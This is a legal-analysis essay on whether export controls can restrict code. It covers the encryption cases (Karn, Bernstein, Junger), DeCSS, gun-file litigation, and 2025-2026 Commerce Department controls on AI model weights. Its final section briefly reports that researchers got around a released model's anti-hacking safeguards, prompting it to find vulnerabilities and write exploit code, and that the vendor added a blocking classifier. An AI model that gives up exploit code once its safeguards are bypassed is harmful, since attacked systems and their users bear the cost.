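The Justice Department's 2025 distinction between expressive and functional material has a precedent in the export rules for encryption software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In November 1996 President Clinton directed officials to control such software for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value" it might have. His order relied on IEEPA. Three people who wanted to publish encryption programs were already in court, and they could now argue both that code is speech and that IEEPA gives the president no power over information. An AI developer facing a halt order could make the same two arguments.

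### Licences, books and a lapsed statute

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that a trained reader can follow. A compiler program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Government lawyers stressed in a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that this translation takes seconds and requires no skill. Some languages need no compiler because another program converts the source code as it runs. Clinton's order therefore treated source code, object code and encryption hardware alike.

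Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act. Clinton then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which added it to its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The statute behind those regulations, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had expired in August 1994. As presidents had done during earlier lapses, Clinton declared an emergency and continued the regulations under emergency powers. He later presented the encryption controls as further steps to address that emergency. In 1997, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore treated an executive order resting on IEEPA as the "sole basis for the regulations".

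The Commerce Department required a licence to send encryption software anywhere except Canada, although it exempted some commercial products after a single review. Posting an encryption program on a website counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover most software once it was public, but they still controlled encryption software, even if foreigners could already get the same program elsewhere.

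Printed matter was exempt from export controls, so anyone could send a book containing encryption source code abroad, but they needed a licence to send the same code on a disk or CD-ROM. The Commerce Department reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could easily scan.

### Karn's disk

Philip Karn, an engineer, had already challenged the distinction between books and disks in 1994, under the State Department's rules. He asked whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed at the back. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, which the department classified as a munition. He sued, arguing that the decision was irrational and violated the First Amendment.

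In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) ruled against Karn on every point. The munitions statute barred judges from reviewing officials' decisions about which items to put on the munitions list, so only the constitutional claims remained. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code together with its comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. He doubted that the code would qualify without the comments, calling source code "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

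Karn argued that intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, applied only to conduct and that his disk was pure speech. Richey answered that the test depends on the government's reason for a rule, not on the form of the expression. The government feared that foreign intelligence targets would use encryption to hide their messages, a concern unrelated to any ideas on the disk. Karn also objected that the controls were pointless because the programs were available abroad. Richey called that a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to examine it. His refusal to consider whether the controls worked made the test much easier for the government to meet than its wording suggests.

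Karn had also cited *Minneapolis Star*, which struck down a special tax on ink and paper, and called his disk a "tool of speech". Richey thought the comparison misplaced because the Minnesota tax had singled out publications. A government defending a limit on computing power could make the same argument, though it would be weaker if the limit applied only to training AI models.

The move to Commerce put the disk under IEEPA while Karn's appeal was pending. Unlike the munitions statute, IEEPA does not bar judges from reviewing officials' decisions, so in January 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington returned the case to the trial court without deciding the constitutional questions. Karn asked Commerce to classify the disk and got the same answer.

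The two sides then argued about how much work it took to turn the book into a disk. Karn had scanned one of the printed programs himself and had it running within hours. The government pointed out that he had to find and correct errors on five occasions, including some where the scanner had confused the digit 0 with the letter O, and said most people could not have done so.

Bass and Cooper (1998) replied on Karn's behalf with the example of the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy in *Plaintiff's Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The program's distributors had lawfully exported its source code as 14 printed books, scanned the pages in Europe and released a working copy there. The Commerce Department had also let another applicant post code that included two of the algorithms on Karn's disk. These facts suggest that the controls only delayed the spread of such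 programs, though the delay may have had some value to an intelligence agency. The case produced no appellate ruling on the First Amendment or the informational materials exception.

### Bernstein and the limits of IEEPA

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it in English, along with two short C programs that implemented it. After the State Department classified the programs as munitions, he sued, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. In December she held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules.

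Her third opinion began with IEEPA. She held that she could not review Clinton's decision to use the act but could review whether Commerce's rules complied with it. She rejected Bernstein's three arguments that they did not.

Bernstein first argued that no foreigner had an interest in his software. Patel held that the statute covers many kinds of property and interest, "both direct and indirect", and that encryption software qualified. She did not say which foreigner had an interest in a program that an American had written and not yet sent abroad. Bass and Cooper similarly argued in Karn's case that no foreign property interest exists when an American gives away his own software online. An AI developer who releases weights for free could use their argument, but Patel's reading would be an obstacle.

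Bernstein also relied on the exception for personal communications. Patel thought it too narrow to cover software in general, and noted that encryption programs could be worth billions of dollars in exports, which would count as a transfer of value.

Bernstein's last objection relied on the informational materials exception. The negotiators of the 1994 amendment had written that the original text was meant to protect imports and exports of anything "protected under the First Amendment". Patel had already held that the First Amendment protected source code, so Bernstein had a strong claim that his programs were exempt. The government replied that Congress would have mentioned software if it had meant to exempt it. In Karn's case, it added that Karn's reading would free unpublished know-how, such as how to build a nuclear facility, from export control under IEEPA.

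Patel relied on the exception's "otherwise controlled" limit, without deciding whether software counts as informational material. The limit at the time cited two sections of the Export Administration Act. Clinton had made encryption subject to both, so Patel concluded that Commerce could regulate it "regardless of its informational content". Bernstein argued that Congress had meant those sections as they applied in April 1994, when the State Department still controlled encryption. OFAC had adopted the same cut-off date in its Iran regulations. Patel thought it would be odd for Congress to let presidents control sensitive items but freeze the list on a particular day.

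Bass and Cooper pointed to a weakness in this reasoning. The Export Administration Act had expired, so the controls existed only because of IEEPA, the statute whose power the exception limits. On Patel's reading, a president could use IEEPA to put information on a control list and then cite the list as proof that the exception did not apply.

The government's best reply was that in 1977 the House committee responsible for IEEPA had said it expected presidents to use the act to continue the export regulations when the export statute lapsed. That supports keeping existing controls in force, but it is less helpful for encryption, which Clinton added to Commerce's list two years after the statute had expired. Congress has since replaced the expired statute, which changes the argument for today's controls on AI models.

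Patel separated the two protections that Judge Ryskamp had linked in the Cuban painting case. She found that Snuffle was speech but that IEEPA still applied to it. Bernstein lost his statutory claim and won his constitutional one, and the TikTok creators in Philadelphia later had the opposite result.

### Defects in the licensing scheme

The government argued that its rules targeted programming a computer to scramble data, which it said is not expression. Patel called encryption programs "functional speech", meaning that they can be useful and still express ideas. She compared the rules to an ordinance requiring permits for newspaper racks, which the Supreme Court had treated as a threat to free expression in 1988. A rack is not expressive, but controlling racks affects the supply of newspapers. Similarly, controlling exports of code affects scientists, who export it when they publish, lecture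 abroad or write to colleagues.

The rules therefore had to meet the requirements that the Supreme Court had set out in *Freedman*, the film censorship case, and applied to sexually oriented businesses in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990). An official must decide within a specified, reasonable time. The applicant must have prompt access to a judge. The government must bear the burden of going to court to defend a refusal and of proving its case there. Patel found the encryption rules "woefully inadequate" for these reasons:

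- **Time.** Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An internal appeal had to end only "within a reasonable time".
- **Judicial review.** The regulations made the appeal decision final and closed to the courts.
- **Standards.** Officials judged each case by whether the export suited national security and foreign policy interests, so they could refuse almost anything by citing those interests.

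She thought the most serious defect was the lack of standards. A National Research Council report had found companies reluctant to criticise the controls because they feared it would hurt their next application. She also held that national security, "without more", could not justify a prior restraint, citing the Pentagon Papers decision.

A president who required licences for releasing weights could easily fix much of this by setting a 30-day limit, publishing specific criteria and providing for a quick hearing before a judge. The Supreme Court has also relaxed the requirements since 1997. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) it held that a permit scheme for events in public parks did not need *Freedman*'s deadlines or its rule on who must go to court, because the scheme was content-neutral. The scheme still needed adequate standards and effective judicial review. Patel had not decided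 whether the encryption rules were content-neutral. The government would now argue that a licence requirement for weights is content-neutral because it concerns what a model can do, and that *Thomas* therefore applies.

Patel also criticised the rule on books. At the hearing, government lawyers admitted that a skilled person could turn printed code into a working program, and she said the rule made encryption harder to obtain "only for the more inept". The people most dangerous to national security would take the trouble to convert the code. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had complained that its journal *Science* appeared both in print and online, so the same article could need a licence online but not in print. Richey had accepted the distinction in 1996 because he asked only whether it was rational, and code on a disk did take less effort to use than code in a book.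 His standard would let the government regulate the easier route even if it left a harder one open.

Patel declared the rules unconstitutional but limited her order because the questions were new and the government would appeal. The order protected only Bernstein and people who used, discussed or published his program.

### A withdrawn opinion and a change in the rules

On 6 May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1999) upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She stressed that much software is not expressive, and she did not rule on object code, partly because the record contained nothing about expressive uses of it. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, considered encryption code mainly a tool and would not have let Bernstein challenge the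 whole scheme.

That opinion is no longer law. On 30 September 1999, the court withdrew it after a majority of the eligible judges voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger panel (Hug, 1999). The government had asked for the rehearing, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein (EFF, 1999).

Commerce relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the larger panel had ruled. People could then post publicly available encryption source code online without a licence, provided they notified the government. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a 2001 text from Commerce's bureau BXA, includes both this exemption and the old rule that exempted printed books but not disks. Bernstein's case returned to the trial court, and a later challenge to the revised rules ended in 2003 without a decision on whether they were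 constitutional.

The government twice changed its rules while an appeal was under way, first by moving encryption export controls to the Commerce Department and then by relaxing them. A president facing a serious challenge to a halt order could do the same. Relaxing the order would help publishers, but the courts might never rule on the original version.

### Junger's course materials

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. According to his complaint (EFF, *junger complaint*), he wanted to put a casebook, handouts and an encryption program he had written in 1993 on his web server. He also worried that the export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the programs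 and for the chapter in electronic form if it included them.

Junger lost in the trial court in July 1998. In *Junger v. Daley*, Gwin (1998) held that encryption source code is in most cases too functional for First Amendment protection. He thought that exporting it was conduct that might occasionally communicate something. Lawyers at Venable (1998) told the judge in Karn's case that Gwin had expressly disagreed with Patel. Gwin's ruling and Junger's appeal both centred on the First Amendment, so *Bernstein* remains more useful than *Junger* on IEEPA's exception.

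On 4 April 2000, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed Judge Gwin's ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which communicates to musicians even though most people cannot read it. Code's ability to make a machine do something did not remove the protection, but it did affect how much regulation the government could justify, and the judges chose intermediate scrutiny as the test.

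In Junger v. Daley, the Sixth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny more strictly than Judge Richey had in Karn v. Department of State. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that its rules would directly and materially reduce them. The judges accepted that national security might outweigh the interest in exchanging code, but they found the record insufficient to decide. Commerce had also changed its rules three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones, without striking down any regulation.

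### "Code is speech" as precedent

In a 2026 criticism of export controls on AI models, EFF credited the encryption litigation with helping to establish the principle that "code is speech". The principle has less appellate support than the phrase suggests. *Junger* binds federal trial judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Patel's rulings, like those in the TikTok cases, bind no other judge, and the Ninth Circuit's opinion has no force. Judges have since debated the principle in cases about DVD decryption code and gun-printing files.

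*Junger* prevents a judge in those four states from dismissing a free speech claim merely because source code is functional. The government must produce evidence of harm, and a vague appeal to national security should not be enough. But the decision allows regulations of code that meet intermediate scrutiny, and it leaves open whether any particular control does. Even Patel wrote that her finding "does not serve to remove encryption technology from all government regulation". None of these courts held that source code is information under IEEPA, so a developer who proved that its code was speech would still have to establish that separately.

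These cases would most help publishers of research if a halt order covered their work. The training code that accompanies an AI paper is ordinary source code, written by people for other people to read and reuse. An order that required a licence before anyone posted it would closely resemble the scheme Patel rejected, and in Ohio the government would have to justify the order under *Junger*. The history of *Applied Cryptography* also suggests that researchers would print whatever the order did not cover.

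Weights are closer to object code than to source code, and they resemble a musical score even less than object code does, because nobody first wrote them in a readable language. The musical comparison would therefore be of little help to a developer who wanted to publish a weights file. The developer would have a better chance with the kind of evidence Fletcher found missing for object code, such as testimony from researchers who exchange weights to examine how a model works, test another team's results or show what a training method produces.

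## DVD decryption code and gun-printing files

In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a restriction on a program that unlocked DVDs satisfied the First Amendment. None of the encryption cases ended with an appeals court ruling on that question for a restriction on code. In 2000 the Second Circuit had held that the signals from a trading program were not protected speech, at least as the seller marketed them. In later disputes over files for 3D-printed guns, the deciding question has been which of these two approaches a court should take to a file that people value mainly for what it does.

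### Trading signals in Vartuli

Starting in 1989, Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO, sold a system called Recurrence for trading currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency at a set price on a later date. The first two versions were books and the next three were software. Customers fed live market prices into the software, which generated buy and sell signals. AVCO advertised that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, but that figure came from simulated trades, and customers who followed the signals lost money.

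The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, sued AVCO for fraud and for failing to register as a trading adviser. The fraud claim raised no real constitutional difficulty, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. The registration claim was harder. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, Sack (2000) accepted that requiring someone to register before speaking is a classic prior restraint, and that words on a screen deserve as much protection as words on paper.

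Sack upheld the registration requirement without applying any First Amendment scrutiny, because he found that Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not speech. AVCO had told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and had promised that there was nothing to interpret. The signals were meant to produce a trade without "the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". Sack thought it irrelevant that the link between the program and the broker was a person and not an electronic circuit.

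The ruling was narrower than that reasoning might suggest. Sack thought Recurrence might well have been protected speech for customers who treated its signals as advice to consider, as some probably had. The trial judge had forbidden AVCO to act as a trading adviser without registering, which would have stopped it from publishing the program even as an academic commentary on the markets. Sack sent that order back so that the judge could limit it to automatic trading systems. He also noted that doctors, army officers and restaurant customers give instructions all the time, and warned courts not to assume that such statements lack protection.

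So the same program could be speech in one sale and not in another, depending on how the seller presented it and expected people to use it. A cautious seller could rewrite the advertisements, but a judge could still look at what customers did with the program.

### DeCSS and the click of a mouse

Film studios began releasing DVDs in 1997 with encryption called CSS, so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player, apparently because he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux. He wrote a program called DeCSS that made an unlocked copy of the film on a DVD. The copy was almost identical in quality, and users could compress it and send it over the internet.

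The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids trafficking in technology designed mainly to get around such locks. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article about DeCSS on his website with its source code and object code at the end. He said that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued him, and Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that did. The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001).

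The judges first agreed with Corley that code can be speech. They reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and like the Sixth Circuit in *Junger*, they compared programs to musical scores. They distinguished *Vartuli* because it involved different audiences. That case concerned what a programmer communicates to a computer, which the First Amendment never protects, and to a program's user, which it sometimes protects. Corley's case involved a third kind of communication, from one programmer to another. Because experienced programmers can read object code as well as source code, the court did not limit its reasoning to source code.

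Corley then argued that the government may regulate code no more freely than a recipe or a blueprint, which also tells someone how to make a thing. The court rejected the comparison. A recipe produces nothing until a person understands it, decides to follow it and cooks, whereas a program can do its work after one click. The judges considered that "momentary intercession of human action" too slight to matter. They treated code as a mixture of speech and non-speech, like burning a draft card. Because Congress had banned DeCSS for unlocking DVDs, regardless of what it taught programmers, the court found the ban content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

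The judges upheld the ban. They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and accepted that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films. Corley had not suggested a way to stop a working tool from spreading instantly worldwide while burdening his message less. He lost even though he had published the code as a journalist, in support of a story.

Kaplan had already answered the best objection to this reasoning. A legal scholar had argued that a program's function is only "a proxy for effects or harm", because code injures nobody until someone chooses to run it. The scholar said judges who focus on function therefore skip the question of whether publication causes the harm. Kaplan agreed that function was a proxy, but thought the causal link was short enough in this case. Anyone who received DeCSS could make perfect copies of both the film and the program, and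 so many people wanted to bypass such locks that some certainly would. Kaplan's argument depends on the particular program, and would be weaker for code that only a few specialists could use or that needed months of further work before it did any harm.

### Gun files and the State Department

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, published files for a plastic single-shot pistol, the Liberator, in 2013. A person with a 3D printer could use them to make the parts of a working gun with no serial number. The State Department, which then controlled exports of such weapons, treated an internet posting as an export, as the encryption rules had. It told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether it needed a licence. The company complied, then sued in 2015.

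The trial judge in Texas treated the files as speech for the purposes of an early ruling, applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to suspend the export rules. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal by two votes to one, without deciding whether the company would probably win its First Amendment claim. The majority compared the harm each side would suffer while the case continued. Keeping the rules in place would cause the company only a delay if it eventually won, but a government win after the files had gone online would achieve little, because the files would stay in circulation. Judge Edith Jones dissented, calling the licensing scheme a prior restraint and objecting that her colleagues had avoided the main question.

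Under the majority's reasoning, even a publisher with a good constitutional argument could be denied a temporary injunction, because publishing any file online is hard to reverse. That would be a serious obstacle to a developer who wanted to release model weights during a halt. Judge Beeler did grant an injunction in the WeChat case, partly because the ban itself would have caused most of the immediate harm.

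In 2018 the State Department settled, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay part of its legal costs. *Defense Distributed v. Platkin*, an account by the Second Amendment Foundation, the gun-rights group that sued alongside the company, describes the publication as authorised by a State Department licence. A group of states led by Washington then sued the department. On 31 July 2018 Judge Robert Lasnik, in Seattle, suspended the permission, and in 2019 he set it aside because the department had neither notified Congress as required nor given a reasoned explanation. He did not decide whether the files were speech. He considered the burden on the company modest because it could still mail the files to customers inside the United States, which it did for some months on USB drives and memory cards.

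The government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's export rules in 2020. The Ninth Circuit let the change stand in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to add items to the munitions list or remove them. That bar had also defeated part of Philip Karn's case over his encryption disk. Commerce requires a licence to post gun files that are ready for a printer to use, so whether a file needs one depends on how much a person still has to do before printing.

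### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit's test

New Jersey's attorney general wrote to Defense Distributed in July 2018 threatening to sue unless it stopped publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to distribute computer-aided design files "or other code or instructions" to an unlicensed person in New Jersey if the recipient could use them to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and the foundation sued in Texas, and a judge there transferred their claims to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit held the transfer unlawful and asked for the case back, but the New Jersey court kept it and dismissed the suit in 2023.

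The Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 12 February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an opinion by Krause (2026). One of the three judges was Anthony Scirica, who had written *Amirnazmi*. They held that the First Amendment can cover code but that a court may not assume it does. The person claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code involves expressing or communicating ideas. Krause listed five considerations:

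- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

She did not apply the list to the gun files because the complaint gave too little detail about them. It listed many file formats without explaining which ones a printer could use. It mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, which might have meant a history of the pistol, something the law does not forbid. It also claimed, without details, that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge had told the plaintiffs what to add, but they declined to amend the complaint. The suit therefore ended without the court choosing a level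 of scrutiny or ruling on whether New Jersey had good enough reasons for its law.

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to music in *Junger*. A score has no purely functional use, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. Borrowing from the law professor Orin Kerr, she added that a bank robbery would teach onlookers how to rob a bank, yet nobody thinks the First Amendment covers it. She preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products, like a compass.

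The plaintiffs had also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court had said in *Sorrell*, the pharmacy records case, that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause dismissed the Court's statement as unnecessary to its decision. Her answer weakens the claim that the First Amendment protects everything that conveys information, but not necessarily the claim that IEEPA's exception covers it. An aeronautical chart is plainly "information" in the ordinary sense, even if it is not speech. A developer in the Third Circuit could now have reason to base its IEEPA argument on the word "information" rather than on the free speech cases.

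The plaintiffs also called the law too vague, because what "may be used" to make a gun depends on the user's skill. Krause replied in the ruling that the law covers digital models that can program a printer to produce a gun, whatever else they can do, and that juries decide such technical questions every day. Officials could draw on that answer to defend an order that defined forbidden files by a specific capability, but not one that banned "dangerous" software.

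### Readers, judgement and the aim of the rule

Three questions recur in the courts' opinions, though the courts have not adopted a single formula. The first two mostly concern whether code is speech, and the third mostly determines how strictly a court examines the rule.

Code is most likely to count as speech when people read it. Corley's website had readers who could follow a program, and cryptographers exchanged source code to check one another's work. A publisher's claim is much weaker if the only recipient is a machine. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit was satisfied that programmers can and do learn from code. Krause's opinion for the Third Circuit demands more evidence, showing who will read the particular code and what they will learn from it.

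Courts also ask whether a person must exercise judgement before the code has any effect. Physical effort does not count as judgement. Recurrence's customers had to telephone a broker, yet Sack thought they contributed nothing, because AVCO expected them to obey. A recipe is still protected even if a cook follows it just as obediently, so protection must depend partly on what the author invites the reader to do.

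Gun files resemble both a recipe and DeCSS but don't fit neatly with either. The company's lawyers say that making a gun requires further software, equipment, materials and human judgement. New Jersey could answer that much of this work is operating a machine, which doesn't require understanding the design.

Last, judges ask whether the government is restricting ideas or effects. The copyright act applied to any technology designed mainly to defeat the locks, including physical devices that conveyed no ideas, which is good evidence that Congress cared about the effect. A ban on articles explaining how CSS worked would have restricted ideas and faced strict scrutiny. The New Jersey law is harder to classify. It describes files by what they make a printer do, but the company says the state passed it to silence one publisher, and cites the attorney general's warning at the signing ceremony,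 "we will come after you". The Third Circuit did not rule on that argument.

### Whether the test protects too little

In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), written by its lawyers, makes the main criticism of the test. All code makes computers do things, so a rule that treats function as a reason to doubt protection casts doubt on all code. The lawyers want judges to start from *Junger*, accept that code which communicates is speech, and consider its function only when deciding whether the government has justified its rule. Courts already treat threats and incitement in roughly this way, accepting that they are words and asking when the government may punish them. The lawyers add that a publisher of unfamiliar technology may need expert evidence just to avoid dismissal, before either side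 has had to disclose anything.

Krause's opinion contains much of the reply. If all code were speech, anyone accused of distributing ransomware could raise a First Amendment defence, and so could a manufacturer whose defective software injured someone. Ordinary safety rules for cars and household appliances, which run on code, would need a constitutional justification. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by Everytown Law, a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, defends placing the burden on the person who claims protection. The Supreme Court said much the same in 1984 about people who claim their conduct is expressive.

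The reply is convincing about ransomware and car brakes, though the government would probably win those cases under intermediate scrutiny too. It also shows that the test does not exclude all code, since a programmer who publishes source code with a paper so that colleagues can check the method could easily meet all five considerations. The petition itself accepts *Vartuli* and draws the line at "communication to human beings", which is close to Krause's position. The two sides differ most over who loses when the evidence is weak. *Junger* puts the burden on the government, whereas the Third Circuit's test requires the publisher to prove first that the code is expressive; otherwise the government need not prove anything.

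That difference matters most in urgent cases. According to Blackman and Flores, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five considerations two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling. The judge refused temporary relief to the company CTRLPew because its pleadings did not include the facts needed to apply them. A laboratory or university challenging a halt order might have only days to prepare, and it would need statements ready from the researchers who read and use its code.

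The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond to the petition (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The justices usually ask for a response before they agree to hear a case, but they deny most petitions even after asking for one. The petition also asks them to resolve the dispute over the transfer from Texas, and they could take the case for that reason alone.

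For now, the answer depends on where a publisher sues. Courts in Ohio must follow *Junger*, those in New York must follow *Corley*, and those in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must apply Krause's five considerations. In California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein* opinion has no precedential force, so a trial judge could adopt any of the three approaches.

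## Commerce Department controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

The government could treat posting encryption code or gun files online as an export because foreigners could download them. Since 2025 the Commerce Department has applied export law to AI models twice. It published a rule on model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about two models whose weights the public could not download. Anthropic switched both off worldwide the same day.

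Both actions relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which replaced the expired statute from the encryption cases. Commerce applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA does not require the president to declare an emergency. A Commerce control might trigger the "otherwise controlled" limit on IEEPA's informational materials exception, and so widen what the president can do under IEEPA.

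### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau formerly called BXA, announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned sales of advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

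BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That number doesn't measure danger, but developers can count operations during training, and models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Sending such weights abroad required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and a group of allied countries. The rule also covered some weights produced in other countries. BIS put the weights in a new entry on its control list, 4E091, which classifies them as technology (E) rather than software (D).

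The rule exempted published weights. The EAR already excluded published material in general, but BIS also judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks at that time, partly because the best published models were less powerful than the best closed ones. The rule also left out closed models weaker than the strongest published model, since requiring a licence achieves little if a rival can download something better. Each strong open release would therefore have reduced what the rule controlled. BIS based the exemption on its view of the risks and benefits in early 2025 and did not concede that developers have a right to publish.

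Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but shortly before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS promised a formal rescission and a replacement. Later accounts differ on the rule's status. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it rescinded, while Mayer Brown calls it subject to a policy of non-enforcement. The policy analyst Chris McGuire said in a discussion published by ChinaTalk that the administration was simply not enforcing it. If the entry for weights is still in the regulations, a government lawyer could argue that the most advanced closed weights are "controlled" even though nobody needs a licence in practice.

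### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was publicly available, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code to exploit one.

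On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company now needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term broadly covers anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to a customer in Toronto, a foreign student in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

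Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but they lost access too because, as Anthropic later explained, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A provider that already verified its customers' identities might have kept its American service running.

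Officials call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It tells one company that it needs a licence, takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown, this one cited two legal grounds:

- **Emerging technology.** A section of ECRA tells Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and allows interim controls.
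- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the letter's scope poorly, because a rule about a few countries does not obviously justify a licence requirement for Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but called the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The government could argue that only a worldwide rule would work because online customers can disguise their location, but the letter did not include that argument.

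The first ground raises a procedural question, because ECRA requires Commerce to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process that includes public comment. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process in a letter dated 18 June and published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They also asked whether other models with similar abilities, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted.

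According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran this test in its own defence, but outsiders could check it, and it bears on whether limiting access to the two restricted models kept anything from an attacker.

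### Partial relief and the lawsuit

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

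Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. Commerce thus obtained changes to a product and to the company's future conduct without publishing a standard that other developers could follow. The administration later drew up a framework for advanced models but had still not released it by 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

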